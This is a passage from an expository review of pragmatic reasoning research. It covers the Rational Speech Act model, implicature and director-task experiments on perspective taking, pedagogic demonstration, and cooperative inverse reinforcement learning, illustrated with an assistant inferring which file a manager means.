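That is slightly more than 0.8, the average of 0.6 and 1, because a speaker who sees only the squares says "blue" more often. Hearing the word therefore raises the probability that she cannot see the circle from 1/2 to 6/11. The result also depends on the assumption in step 2. If a speaker who sees only the squares meant each one a third of the time, and otherwise had nothing to point out, the result would be 7/9, or 0.78.

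The same arithmetic helps with the manager's request. Suppose she could have written "the report", "the draft" or "the final version", all equally easy to write. If she knows about both files, "the report" is half as likely as the exact name to get her the right one, so she uses it a third of the time, whichever file she means. The assistant then learns nothing about which she wants. If she knows only about the draft, "the report" and "the draft" are equally likely to get it for her, and she uses each half the time. Suppose the assistant considers these two cases equally likely, and thinks she is equally likely to want either file if she knows about both. It should then conclude that she means the draft with probability 0.8, partly because her vague phrase is evidence that she knows about only one report.

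*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether people make this kind of allowance, using the word "some". "Some of the letters contain cheques" is strictly true when all of them do, but listeners normally take it to mean "some but not all". This follows from the model. A speaker who knows that all three letters contain cheques can say "all", which leaves the literal listener in no doubt, or "some", which gives him a one-in-three chance of being right. With α = 1, she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If only one or two letters contain cheques, she has to say "some". A listener who thought one, two and three equally likely, and then hears "some", gives three a probability of (1/4) / (1 + 1 + 1/4), or 1/9. This reasoning fails if the speaker has opened only some of the letters, because she would not know enough to say "all".

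In their first experiment, 50 people read stories such as one about Laura, whose company gets three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. Laura says on the phone how many letters she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then split $100 in bets across the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet far less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, their bets on two and three cheques did not differ reliably.

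The second experiment, also with 50 people, replaced "some" with a number word, which raises the same issue if "one" literally means "at least one". When Laura had looked at all three letters and reported one cheque, participants bet on exactly one. When she had looked at two and reported one, they bet more on one than on three but not reliably more on one than on two. This makes sense because she would have reported two if both letters she looked at had contained cheques, and the unopened letter might still contain one. The best-fitting model, with α = 3.4, had a correlation of 0.96 with the average bets across the two experiments.

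Many participants didn't accept that Laura knew only what she had seen. After she had looked at two letters, participants still bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number. For their main tests, Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded answers that departed too far from the intended state of knowledge. In the first experiment, this removed about two fifths of the answers where Laura had looked at one or two letters. When they included all the answers and used each participant's own estimate of what Laura knew, the correlation was still 0.95, which is good evidence that listeners' interpretations depended on what they thought the speaker knew.

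These results count against theories in which a separate language faculty infers "not all" without using general knowledge. Such a theory could add a rule that suspends the inference when the speaker is ignorant. Goodman and Stuhlmüller reply that it would need further additions to explain the intermediate case of one cheque in two opened letters, while their model already covers it. However, their model assumes that what Laura has looked at is common knowledge.

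### How many rounds people go

Goodman and Stuhlmüller's listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener. The calculation stops there, but it could continue: a more sophisticated speaker could choose her words for the pragmatic listener, a more sophisticated listener could allow for that, and so on. In the scene with the blue square, a second round raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.64 and a third raises it to 0.65. It never passes two thirds, however many rounds follow, so stopping after one round makes little difference.

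Economists have studied the same question in games without language. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel asked groups of people to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. In a level-k model of this game, level-0 players choose at random and average 50. Each higher-level player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below, so a level-1 player chooses 33 and a level-2 player chooses 22. Endless reasoning leads to 0. The average first choice was about 37, and many choices were near 33 and 22.

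Other players are unlikely to all stop reasoning at the same point. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) therefore proposed a cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player at any level expects a mixture of players from all the levels below. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games.

Levels in the Rational Speech Act model alternate between listening and speaking. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) puts the pragmatic listener at level 2, because he reasons about a level 1 speaker, and adds that studies of people have mostly considered this listener and the literal one. A listener between these two assumes that the speaker picks at random among the words that are true of her object. When he hears "blue" in the coloured scene, he does no better than chance at choosing between the blue square and the blue circle,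 because two words are true of each. If the word "circle" were not available, "blue" would be the only true word for the circle, and he would take "blue" to mean the circle with probability 2/3.

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, used this contrast to sort people by level. The in-between listener can solve their "simple" trials, which resemble the scene without the word "circle". Only the pragmatic listener can solve their "complex" trials, which resemble the full scene. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 51 people each played 66 trials as listeners. They chose the intended object in 77 per cent of simple trials and 57 per cent of complex ones, where chance is 50 per cent.

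Few individuals scored close to those averages. Most people either divided their choices about evenly between the two candidates or chose the intended object at least three quarters of the time. Some were at chance on both kinds of trial, some did well only on the simple ones, and some did well on both. The 57 per cent thus combines the results of a minority who reason as the model predicts with those of many who don't. Franke and Degen found that a model allowing different levels of reasoning predicted the data better than one that treated everyone alike, especially for listeners.

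### Two buttons and no agreed meaning

In theory, the rounds of reasoning in the Rational Speech Act model can continue until another round changes nothing. Speaker and listener are then at a fixed point, where each one's choices already follow the model's rule given the other's choices. Benz and Stevens (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*, compare the model with related game-theoretic models, which often involve many rounds of reasoning and assume that each party always takes the best option. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) considers what happens in the Rational Speech Act model as the rounds continue indefinitely.

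There may be several fixed points, so even ideally rational partners might not agree on one. Suppose a woman can press a blue or a red button to tell a partner in another room whether to fetch a blue object or a red one, and they have never discussed what the buttons mean. She could press blue for blue and red for red, or the other way round. Either code works perfectly if both use it, and neither partner would gain by being the only one to change. Pressing at random is also a fixed point, because her partner can then only guess, and if he guesses, it makes no difference what she presses.

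The three equations show why more reasoning doesn't help. It can strengthen an initial leaning towards one code, but it can't create one. Suppose her partner starts with some probability, the same for both buttons, that a press refers to an object of the button's own colour. If both objects are equally likely, each round raises the odds to the power α. With α = 2, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three, while 0.40 falls to 0.04 after three. Two partners who start on opposite sides of one half therefore become nearly certain of opposite codes. With α = 1, the probability doesn't change. With α below 1, each round weakens the initial leaning. For example, with α = 0.5, a probability of 0.80 drops to 0.67 and then to 0.59.

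In *Convention*, Lewis treated this as the basic problem of meaning. In his signalling games, a sender knows what state the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts, and both do well if the act suits the state. His example is the lanterns in the church tower that told Paul Revere whether the British were coming by land or by sea. The plan was one lantern for land and two for sea, but the reverse would have worked as well. On Lewis's view, a signal means what it does because people use it that way and expect each other to, usually because of precedent or agreement. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) describes the Rational Speech Act model as a signalling game with added literal meanings, which both parties know and which provide the initial leaning.

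People can coordinate well even without precedent or agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Partners choose it because each expects the other to find it the obvious one.

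People trying to match a partner's answer do not seem to simply give the first one that comes to mind. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked two groups the same questions. Members of one group could answer as they liked, while members of the other earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. When asked for any positive number, about 11 per cent of the first group chose 7, their most common answer, while about 40 per cent of the second group chose 1. When asked for a boy's name, about 9 per cent of the first group and half of the second wrote John.

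The number choices are the more informative result. If people had guessed which number a partner would pick spontaneously and copied it, they would have chosen 7. Many seem to have looked instead for a rule that picks out a single number and that a partner would also think of, such as choosing the smallest number, 1. This differs from level-k reasoning, which starts from what an unreflective player would do. Later experiments have not settled which account is right. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran two experiments, and one strongly favoured the search for a joint rule while the other favoured the cognitive hierarchy.

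For the buttons, the natural rule is that colours match. This rule also has the advantage that, with three buttons and three colours, there is only one way to match every colour but two ways to mismatch them all. A machine would probably be right to read a blue press as a request for the blue object, but it would be relying on a fact about what people find obvious, which it could not have learned through any amount of recursion.

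### Objections to the model

The speaker chooses from a list of words that the modeller has to supply. In the coloured scene, removing "circle" from the list changes the pragmatic listener's answer from the blue square to the blue circle. Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that modellers have no settled way to decide which alternatives to include. An experiment can set the list by offering participants four words, but a manager writing an email could have written almost anything.

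Degen regards this freedom partly as a strength, since it lets researchers test which alternatives people consider. For example, "some" sounds less natural for a small group of objects when number words are available, and the model predicts this if "two" and "three" are among the alternatives.

She also considers an old puzzle: a speaker who says "some" could have said "all", but could also have said "some but not all". A listener who rejects every more exact alternative would have to reject both, which is a contradiction. The probabilistic model avoids this contradiction. In an example with four cookies, at least one has gone, each possible number is equally likely, and α = 1. If the only alternatives are "some" and "all", a listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of 0.06 to all four having gone. Adding "some but not all" with no penalty raises this to 0.13, still well below the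 literal listener's 0.25. With a penalty of 1 on the model's scale for the longer phrase, the probability is 0.09. A poor list of alternatives can therefore weaken an inference without destroying it, although the case of the missing "circle" shows that it can also reverse one.

A second complaint is that the model has too many adjustable parts. Nothing outside the data fixes α, and Scontras and colleagues note that raising it can have the same effect as adding rounds of reasoning. A listener who reasons for one round with α = 1.32 gives the blue square a probability of 0.64, as does one who reasons for two rounds with α = 1. Extensions to the model add more adjustable parts. When people read that somebody threw marbles into a pool and that "some" of them sank, they infer that not all did, although they would normally expect every marble to sink. The basic model gives those expectations more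 weight than people do. Degen and her colleagues explained the result by modeling a listener who may conclude that the situation is abnormal and that marbles there sometimes float.

That explanation is plausible, but a framework that can add a new unknown after each failure is hard to refute. Scontras and colleagues recommend comparing models by how well they predict the data on average over all the parameter values they allow, which penalizes a model that succeeds only at a few chosen values. Experimental design also helps. In Franke and Degen's complex trials, a listener who assumes that the speaker picks true words at random stays at chance whatever the value of α, so success in these trials is evidence of deeper reasoning. Frank and Goodman's original result did not depend on tuning α.

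Even success on those trials may not reflect reasoning about the speaker. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) argues that researchers should ask participants how they reached their answers. Some participants use strategies that the model does not include. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) describes people who always missed the intended object because they followed a consistent rule, not because they were guessing. They took the message to identify the odd one out, so after "red" they chose the only object that was not red.

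Scontras and colleagues reply that the model, like Grice's account, need not describe the mental steps people take. That defence is weaker where people give different answers, because an account of the problem that speakers and listeners solve should at least specify the answer. The better reply in those cases is to let the model vary from person to person. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) does this by treating the amount of reasoning each person does as another unknown to infer from behaviour. In the paper's colour game, a speaker might call a purplish patch "blue" because a naive listener would take "purple" to mean the patch beside it. A listener who has watched her make several such choices can judge how far ahead she tends to think and interpret her next word accordingly.

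## How far people take account of what their partner knows

In experiments, many adults reach for an object even though they know the speaker cannot see it, and psychologists have argued for more than two decades about why. According to the model, a listener who knows that a screen hides the blue circle from the speaker should stop considering the circle altogether, and most adults would agree if asked.

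### The small candle

In the director task, two people sit on either side of an upright grid of 16 slots, some of which contain objects. One of them, the director, tells the other how to rearrange the objects. A few slots are closed on the director's side, so only the listener can see into them. In one layout from *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), the listener sees three candles, the smallest in a closed slot. The director says, "Now put the small candle above it." He must mean the medium candle, because it is the smaller of the two he can see, but from the listener's side the smallest candle fits his words better.

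The director was a research assistant following a script, although nearly all the listeners took him for another participant. Twenty listeners each worked through 12 layouts. In half of these, the experimenters replaced the hidden candle, or whichever hidden object might have caused confusion, with something irrelevant such as a toy monkey. An eye-tracker recorded where the listeners looked. On average, they looked at the hidden candle about 0.6 seconds before they looked at the one the director meant. They settled on the right candle almost a second and a half later than when the slot held the monkey. In 23 per cent of trials they reached for the hidden object. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the wrong object in the rest. Nobody reached for the irrelevant replacement.

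Listeners in the first experiment may have lost track of which slots were closed, so Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 people. They kept the same slots closed throughout and had the listeners put the hidden objects there themselves. The listeners still reached for the hidden objects in 20 per cent of trials. The researchers concluded that listeners sometimes follow an egocentric heuristic, in which they consider anything that fits the words from their own viewpoint, then use their knowledge of the speaker's view to correct mistakes.

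A later study, *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), found even more errors. *The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) reports that listeners in that study tried to move the hidden object in 30 per cent of cases, and that 71 per cent of them did so at least once in four attempts. The experimenters tried to make the director's ignorance more obvious. They had listeners put the object in an opaque bag, let them practise as director, and in one version gave the director a false belief about what the bag held. None of this helped. Keysar, Lin and Barr argued that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but "do not reliably use" it to interpret what other people do.

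### Where listeners go wrong

Some of the difficulty comes from the materials. The hidden candle is the smallest, so it fits the description "small candle" better than the one the director wants. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus objected in 2008 that a fairer test would use two objects that fit equally well. Brown-Schmidt and Hanna added in 2011 that the experiments didn't compare a hidden candle with a third candle that both people could see. That comparison is needed to find out whether listeners take any account of the director's view, because comparing a hidden candle with a hidden monkey can show only that listeners consider the candle.

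Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller, in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, reanalysed an experiment that included a comparison of two situations. In both, the partners could both see a big banana, a small banana and a big balloon. A listener who has heard only "the big ba…" can't tell the banana from the balloon by sound. In the first situation, both partners could also see a small balloon, so "big" was equally useful for either object. In the second, only the listener could see the small balloon, so the speaker had no reason to call the other one big and probably meant the banana. Listeners looked at the banana more often in the second situation, within about a second of hearing "big". Several other eye-tracking studies, including Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), also found that listeners use the speaker's perspective from the earliest moments, when an egocentric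 bias should be strongest.

These findings rule out the idea that listeners begin with only their own view. They are less of a problem for Keysar and colleagues, who had accepted that knowing what is shared might weaken a listener's interest in objects hidden from the speaker without removing it.

The listener could make errors in working out what the director can see, or in applying that knowledge to the director's words. In two experiments published in 2010, having to switch between perspectives did not change how often adults made mistakes. A third experiment gave two groups the same task with different instructions. One group had to consider what the director could see, and the other had to follow a rule about avoiding slots with a barrier. The correct answers were the same for both groups, but the group that had to consider the director's view made more errors.

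Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) repeated this comparison online with 90 adults in *Error rate on the director's task*, and added a harder kind of perspective-taking. In one version, opaque barriers hid objects from the director. In another, red-tinted barriers changed how their colours looked to him, so that a yellow ball appeared orange. Judging how an object looks to someone else is generally harder than judging whether they can see it, and children learn to do it later. The error rate was 16.7 per cent with opaque barriers, 10.0 per cent with tinted ones and 3.9 per cent for people following a rule. If people erred because they misjudged what the director saw, the tinted barriers should have caused the most errors. Legg and colleagues suggest that either an inferred view may be harder to remember and apply than a rule, or inferring it may leave less attention for everything else.

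A single worked example can prevent most of the errors. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, told all 68 participants in their first experiment that the director did not know about the objects in closed slots and could not ask for them. The researchers then described a director asking for "the short torch" when the shortest torch was hidden from her. Half the participants were told only to consider her perspective. The rest were told that she could not mean the shortest torch and so must mean the middle one. The first group chose the hidden object 55.8 per cent of the time, and the second group 5.5 per cent.

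A second experiment with 100 people tested the two halves of the example separately. The error rate was 38 per cent with neither half, 21 per cent when people heard only which torch the director could not mean, 13 per cent when they heard only which one she must mean, and 9 per cent with both. Only the explanation of what she must mean had a statistically significant effect. Wang and colleagues believe that the example prompts an inference people would otherwise skip. It may also have cleared up confusion about the task, and their evidence against that is fairly weak. Either way, the error rate does not measure a fixed limit on adult ability, because it fell by nine tenths after one example.

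A listener can also do well without thinking about the director, by ignoring the closed slots. To show this, Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, gave 21 pairs of students a computer version with four cells, one of them grey. The grey cell held an object on the listener's screen but was empty on the director's. Halfway through, she secretly moved the grey cell on the director's screen. A director might now see an orange fish and a blue fish and ask for "the orange fish", while the listener still believed that the blue one was hidden from the director. Sixteen of the 21 listeners came to suspect that the director could see the hidden object. The questionnaire asked about this directly, which may have suggested the idea to some of them, but all 16 could give examples of instructions that had made them suspicious.

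Four listeners noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. That strategy succeeds by the usual standard of the director task, but these four had thought less about what the director knew than the people who kept looking at the hidden fish. Rubio-Fernández also points out that the task requires listeners to suspend the sensible assumption that people know about more than they can currently see. An assistant who considered only the files open on the manager's screen would often archive the wrong file.

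### Giving weight to both views

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that people combine their own view with their partner's. For a listener, a simple version is

P(object | words) = w × P(object | words, speaker's view) + (1 − w) × P(object | words, listener's own view)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the partner's view. A listener with w = 0 is completely egocentric, and one with w = 1 considers only what the speaker can see.

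From the director's perspective, "the small candle" refers to the medium candle with probability 1. From the listener's perspective, it refers to the smallest candle, which is hidden from the director, with probability 1. The formula therefore gives the medium candle a probability of w and the smallest a probability of 1 − w. Listeners in the first experiment reached for the hidden object 23 per cent of the time, so w was about 0.77.

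The formula also predicts how often listeners will err when an instruction fits two objects equally well. If the director asks for "the yellow ball" and the listener sees two, one of them hidden from the director, the listener's own view gives each ball a probability of one half. The listener should then choose the hidden ball with probability (1 − w)/2, making errors half as common as with the candle. Legg and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction. With opaque barriers, people chose the hidden object 10.4 per cent of the time when it matched equally well and 21.3 per cent when it matched better, and both figures give a w of 0.79. The formula fits less well with tinted barriers, where the two error rates (3.5 and 16.5 per cent) would need weights of 0.93 and 0.84.

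An average weight may also describe few actual people. If all the listeners behind the 21.3 per cent error rate had used the same weight, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points over the eight instructions each received. The observed standard deviation was 34 points, so some listeners must have erred far more often than others.

Speakers can be described in the same way. In the data that Ryskin and colleagues analysed, 152 people took turns as speaker and listener. Speakers mentioned size 98 per cent of the time when both partners could see two bananas of different sizes, and 8 per cent of the time when there was only one banana. When only the speaker could see the second banana, the listener did not need the word "big", but speakers still mentioned size 66 per cent of the time. If w is the weight speakers gave to the listener's view, solving 0.66 = w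 × 0.08 + (1 − w) × 0.98 gives w = 0.36. As listeners, the same people gave the speaker's view a weight of about 0.73. Ryskin and colleagues warn against comparing the two weights directly, since the second comes from eye movements, but on both estimates the speaker's view counted for more than the listener's. Both weights rose during the session.

The formula summarizes behaviour well, but it takes the weight, w, as given. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, one worked example raised w from 0.44 to 0.95, which the equation could not have predicted.

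### Sharing the effort

Hawkins and colleagues tried to explain why people give their partner's perspective the weight they do, starting with the speaker. A director can see that some slots are hidden from him and may hold objects he doesn't know about. To help the listener pick the right object, he should describe it in more detail than he needs to tell it apart from the objects he can see. They compare him to someone in a busy park pointing out her dog to a friend. Even if she can see only one dog, she may say "the little terrier with the blue collar" in case her friend can see others.

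A listener who expects the speaker to choose his words carefully has less reason to keep checking what the speaker can see. Suppose a proportion q of a director's phrases fit an object hidden from him as well as they fit the one he means. A listener who ignores the director's view will choose wrongly in half of these cases, so attending to it can improve his accuracy by at most q/2. If directors choose their words carefully and q is 0.04, the gain is at most two percentage points, which may be too small to justify constant attention. If the director follows a script whose critical phrases always fit a hidden object, q is 1 for those phrases and the gain is up to 50 points. On this account, listeners in the director task fail because they rely on the speaker to choose his words carefully, which the script prevents him from doing.

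Hawkins and colleagues turned this argument into a model, using the equations of the Rational Speech Act model for the speaker's choice of words. Each partner chooses the weight with the highest value, where

value of w = expected chance of success − k × w

and k is the mental cost of attending fully to the partner's view. The expected chance of success depends on what the partner is likely to do. If the speaker were sure that the listener had a weight of 1, a short phrase would always work and extra words would be wasted. If the listener might be egocentric, each extra feature she mentions rules out more of the objects that could be behind the barriers. A speaker who is unsure which kind of listener she has will therefore say more than she strictly needs to.

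When attention carries no penalty, both partners should give the other's view a weight of 1. With a penalty of k = 0.2, the best weights in the simulation were 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener, and both fell to zero when the penalty was high enough. At a weight of 0.36, the speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square". She doesn't switch to "the blue checked square" until the weight reaches 0.72, so any extra effort short of that would increase her penalty without changing what she says.

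Their first experiment tested whether speakers add words to account for objects they cannot see. In 83 pairs, a director typed messages to help a partner find an object in a small grid. The objects varied in shape, colour and texture. On some trials, curtains hid two cells from the director. Even when no visible object shared the target's shape, so that "the star" would have been enough, directors used an average of 1.3 more words if there were curtains. Without curtains, a similar object in plain view added only 0.6 words. Most of the extra words described texture, which directors otherwise seldom mentioned.

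The second experiment, with 116 pairs, repeated the 2003 study through a chat window. Half the directors had to send the original scripted phrases for the critical objects, and the other half could write what they liked. Listeners tried to move the hidden object 51 per cent of the time with scripted messages and 20 per cent with unscripted ones. Separate judges rated how well each phrase fitted the two objects. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one. The directors' own phrases fitted the intended object much better, although the directors couldn't see the hidden one. Their phrases didn't always distinguish the two, however. When the objects were similar hairbrushes, almost nothing a director might think to add would have told them apart.

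This is strong evidence that the script made speakers less informative than they would naturally be, but weaker evidence for the claim about listeners. A listener who ignored the director's view completely would also make fewer errors with better descriptions, whether or not he had expected them. If listeners adjust their effort to the speaker, as the model claims, they should change when the speaker turns out to be careless. Hawkins and colleagues therefore predicted that the gap between the two groups would narrow. Errors did fall, from an average of 43 per cent on the first critical instruction to 30 per cent on the fourth, but there was no sign that they fell faster with scripted directors. Listeners also learned of each mistake and had to try again, so they may have been learning about the task rather than their partner. Ryskin and colleagues likewise found improvement over time but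 little sign that people adapted to their particular partner, though they note that noisy individual data could hide such an effect.

The account explains several puzzling results. Putting the object in a bag made the director's ignorance plain, but it gave listeners no reason to expect vaguer instructions, so it should not have made them more careful. In a pilot study, Hawkins and colleagues found that listeners made very few errors in simple displays, where considering the other person's view takes little effort, even when the instructions were ambiguous. The account has more difficulty explaining the torch results. All of Wang and colleagues' participants heard about an ambiguous request before they began, and some were also told that the hidden torch could not be the right one. This warned them that the director's words might fit a hidden object. If effort were the explanation, that warning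 should have been enough, yet it had no reliable effect without the rest of the inference. Some listeners may not see how a fact they know helps them interpret what they hear.

Hawkins and colleagues also assume that the cost k exists but leave open whether it comes from memory, attention or something else. They acknowledge that working out the ideal weight anew in each conversation would take more effort than it could save, and suggest that people instead learn suitable habits over many years. In their first experiment, the best estimate of the speakers' weight was 1, so the compromise that the model is meant to explain did not appear. They suggest that the task was too easy for cost to matter.

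Hawkins and Goodman (2016) argued in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* that listeners' apparent failures were in fact successes. The later paper says, more cautiously, that the errors are not necessarily failures of theory of mind. That wording fits the evidence better, because 20 per cent of listeners' choices were still wrong when speakers could say whatever they wanted.

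### What the length of a message reveals

The findings about speakers matter for interpreting messages, whichever explanation of listeners' errors is right. How specific a message is depends partly on how much work the speaker expects the listener to do, so the listener also needs some estimate of that expectation.

A director may give extra detail for at least two reasons. She may ask for "the orange fish" because she can also see a blue one, or in case there are other fish she can't see. The directors in Rubio-Fernández's game had good reason to be careful, since they knew that their partner had an object they lacked. Yet 16 listeners concluded from the colour words that the director could see the hidden object, and only one thought she was just being helpful. The 16 had some grounds for this, because the director repeatedly used colour words when they were needed to tell two similar objects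 apart, and a director who was merely being cautious could have done that only by luck.

A short message is ambiguous in a similar way. The manager who writes "the report" may not know about the final version, or she may trust the assistant to work out which file she means. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, including even odds that she knows about both files, the probability that she means the draft is (1 + r)/(1 + 2r), where r is the chance that she writes "the report" when she knows about both.

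That calculation set r to one third and gave a probability of 0.8 that the manager meant the draft. A manager who expects little of the assistant will spell out which file she wants when she knows there are two. If r is therefore 0.1, the vague phrase is good evidence that she knows of only one file, and the probability that she means the draft rises to 0.92. A manager who expects the assistant to notice which file she has been working on might leave the choice to it most of the time. If r is therefore 0.8, the probability falls to 0.69, and the assistant would do better to check what she was working on before archiving anything.

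## Actions chosen to show a machine what is wanted

People can also act in ways that help a partner understand them. Suppose a woman in an open-plan office wants to use the printer, which is two desks ahead of her and two to the right. The coffee machine is two desks to the right in her own row. She can reach the printer in four steps whether she first walks ahead or to the right. An observer thinks the two goals are equally likely and expects her to take a shortest route, with no preference between equally short ones. If she starts to the right, the probability that she wants the printer falls to one third, because anyone who wanted coffee would also have started that way. Starting ahead raises the probability to one, because the shortest route to the coffee machine doesn't begin in that direction.

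A woman who only wants to print has no reason to prefer either route. If a robot is watching and will help once it identifies her goal, she should start ahead to make that goal clear, and she might do so even if that route were a little longer. Someone who chooses actions partly to inform an observer is pedagogic, while someone who acts only for the task is literal.

### Doing a task and showing it

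*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people choose actions that show an observer their goal. In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other group, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. Two of the goals could each be reached by a route that distinguished that goal from the others or by one that did not. The teachers took the clearer route an average of about 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group, although arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. On the way to the third goal, the teachers changed direction more often than the other group, a difference the researchers' model did not predict.

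The grid in the second experiment had a yellow goal tile worth 10 points, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe or took away 2 points a step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Ho and colleagues analysed the moves of 58 people, all of whom had practised with every set. Half of them just did the task, knowing which colours were safe. The other half had the same knowledge and earned points in the same way, but expected a learner to watch their moves and then play on a different grid. The learner would not see the demonstrator's points, and whatever the learner won would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

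People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while the teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours. The teachers also stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, from which a learner can infer nothing because they are safe under every set of rules. After they first reached a coloured tile, 87 per cent of the teachers' visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for the others. The largest difference was in looping back and forth, with teachers returning to a tile 1.38 times on average and the others 0.10 times.

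Both groups won about the same number of points. Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the detours took the teachers more time but lost them no points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points people would give up to teach. A model of a teacher fitted the teachers' moves better than a model of an ordinary planner did, even when the planner's moves could be as random as needed to fit the data. This suggests that the teachers' paths weren't longer just because they wandered at random.

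The teaching model resembles the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model, with paths in place of words:

P(path | rules) ∝ P(rules | path)^α

The term on the right is what an observer would conclude from inverse planning, assuming that the person is just doing the task. A path has meaning even when nobody is using it to communicate, because an efficient person would take it under some rules and not under others.

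Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from their actions. Although the program was designed on the assumption that nobody was teaching it, it learned the rules better from the teachers' paths.

Teachers' paths also helped human learners. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the paths to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Seeing a teacher's path raised the odds of a correct judgement by about half. Telling participants that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds by only about 14 per cent, although it increased their confidence about as much as a teacher's path did. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the teacher's choice of path.

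### Teachers and learners who allow for each other

The teacher in this model reasons about an observer who doesn't know that anyone is teaching. If the learner does know, he can infer more from each example, and the teacher can choose her examples with that in mind. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, described this situation with two equations:

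P(examples | concept) ∝ P(concept | examples)^α

P(concept | examples) ∝ P(examples | concept) × P(concept)

The first gives the teacher's choice and the second the learner's inference. Each depends on the result of the other, so a solution is again a fixed point. The calculation starts by assuming that the teacher picks examples at random, then repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. As with the two buttons, a different starting point may lead to a different solution. Shafto and colleagues add that people's behavior could match the solution without their consciously going through the rounds.

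One test of the model used a rectangle on a board. The teacher sees the rectangle and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside, and the learner has to draw the rectangle from the labeled points alone. If the learner expects two inside points to lie at opposite corners, he will draw the smallest rectangle that contains both. Opposite corners are then the best points for the teacher to mark, so the learner's expectation is correct.

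Eighteen students played the teacher. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the points they placed inside the rectangles were in the corner regions, and 97 per cent of those they placed outside were close to the edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

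These teachers' only task was to teach. Someone with a helper usually wants a job done, and cares what the helper believes only because it affects the job.

### One payoff and one player who knows it

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. In one example, they make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items, and then the robot can make many more.

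| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and whose turn it is |
| A_H | The person's actions | Make two staples, two paperclips or one of each |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items are added to her stock |
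| Θ | The possible goals; only the person sees the actual one, θ | Any number from 0 to 1, for how much she values paperclips relative to staples |
| R | The payoff that both receive | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and goals, which both know | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A discount on later payoffs, between 0 and 1 | 1, so both turns count fully |

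Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. A literal person would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

A literal person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint plan, she does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that doing a task expertly is not always the best way to demonstrate it. The benefit in this game is small, since the total payoff averaged over all values of θ rises from 69 to about 69.3.

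They found a clearer benefit in simulations of a navigation task, where demonstrations designed to teach did better on every measure than demonstrations that only maximized the person's own payoff. The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expected perfect behaviour would predict the same path for many different goals, so the person could not show it which goal was hers.

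The game contains no separate reward for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to inform the robot because she receives whatever reward it earns, and the robot has a reason to learn because it earns little by pursuing the wrong goal. Neither can gain by misleading the other. The robot also does not adopt the person's desires. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some rather than start wanting coffee itself.

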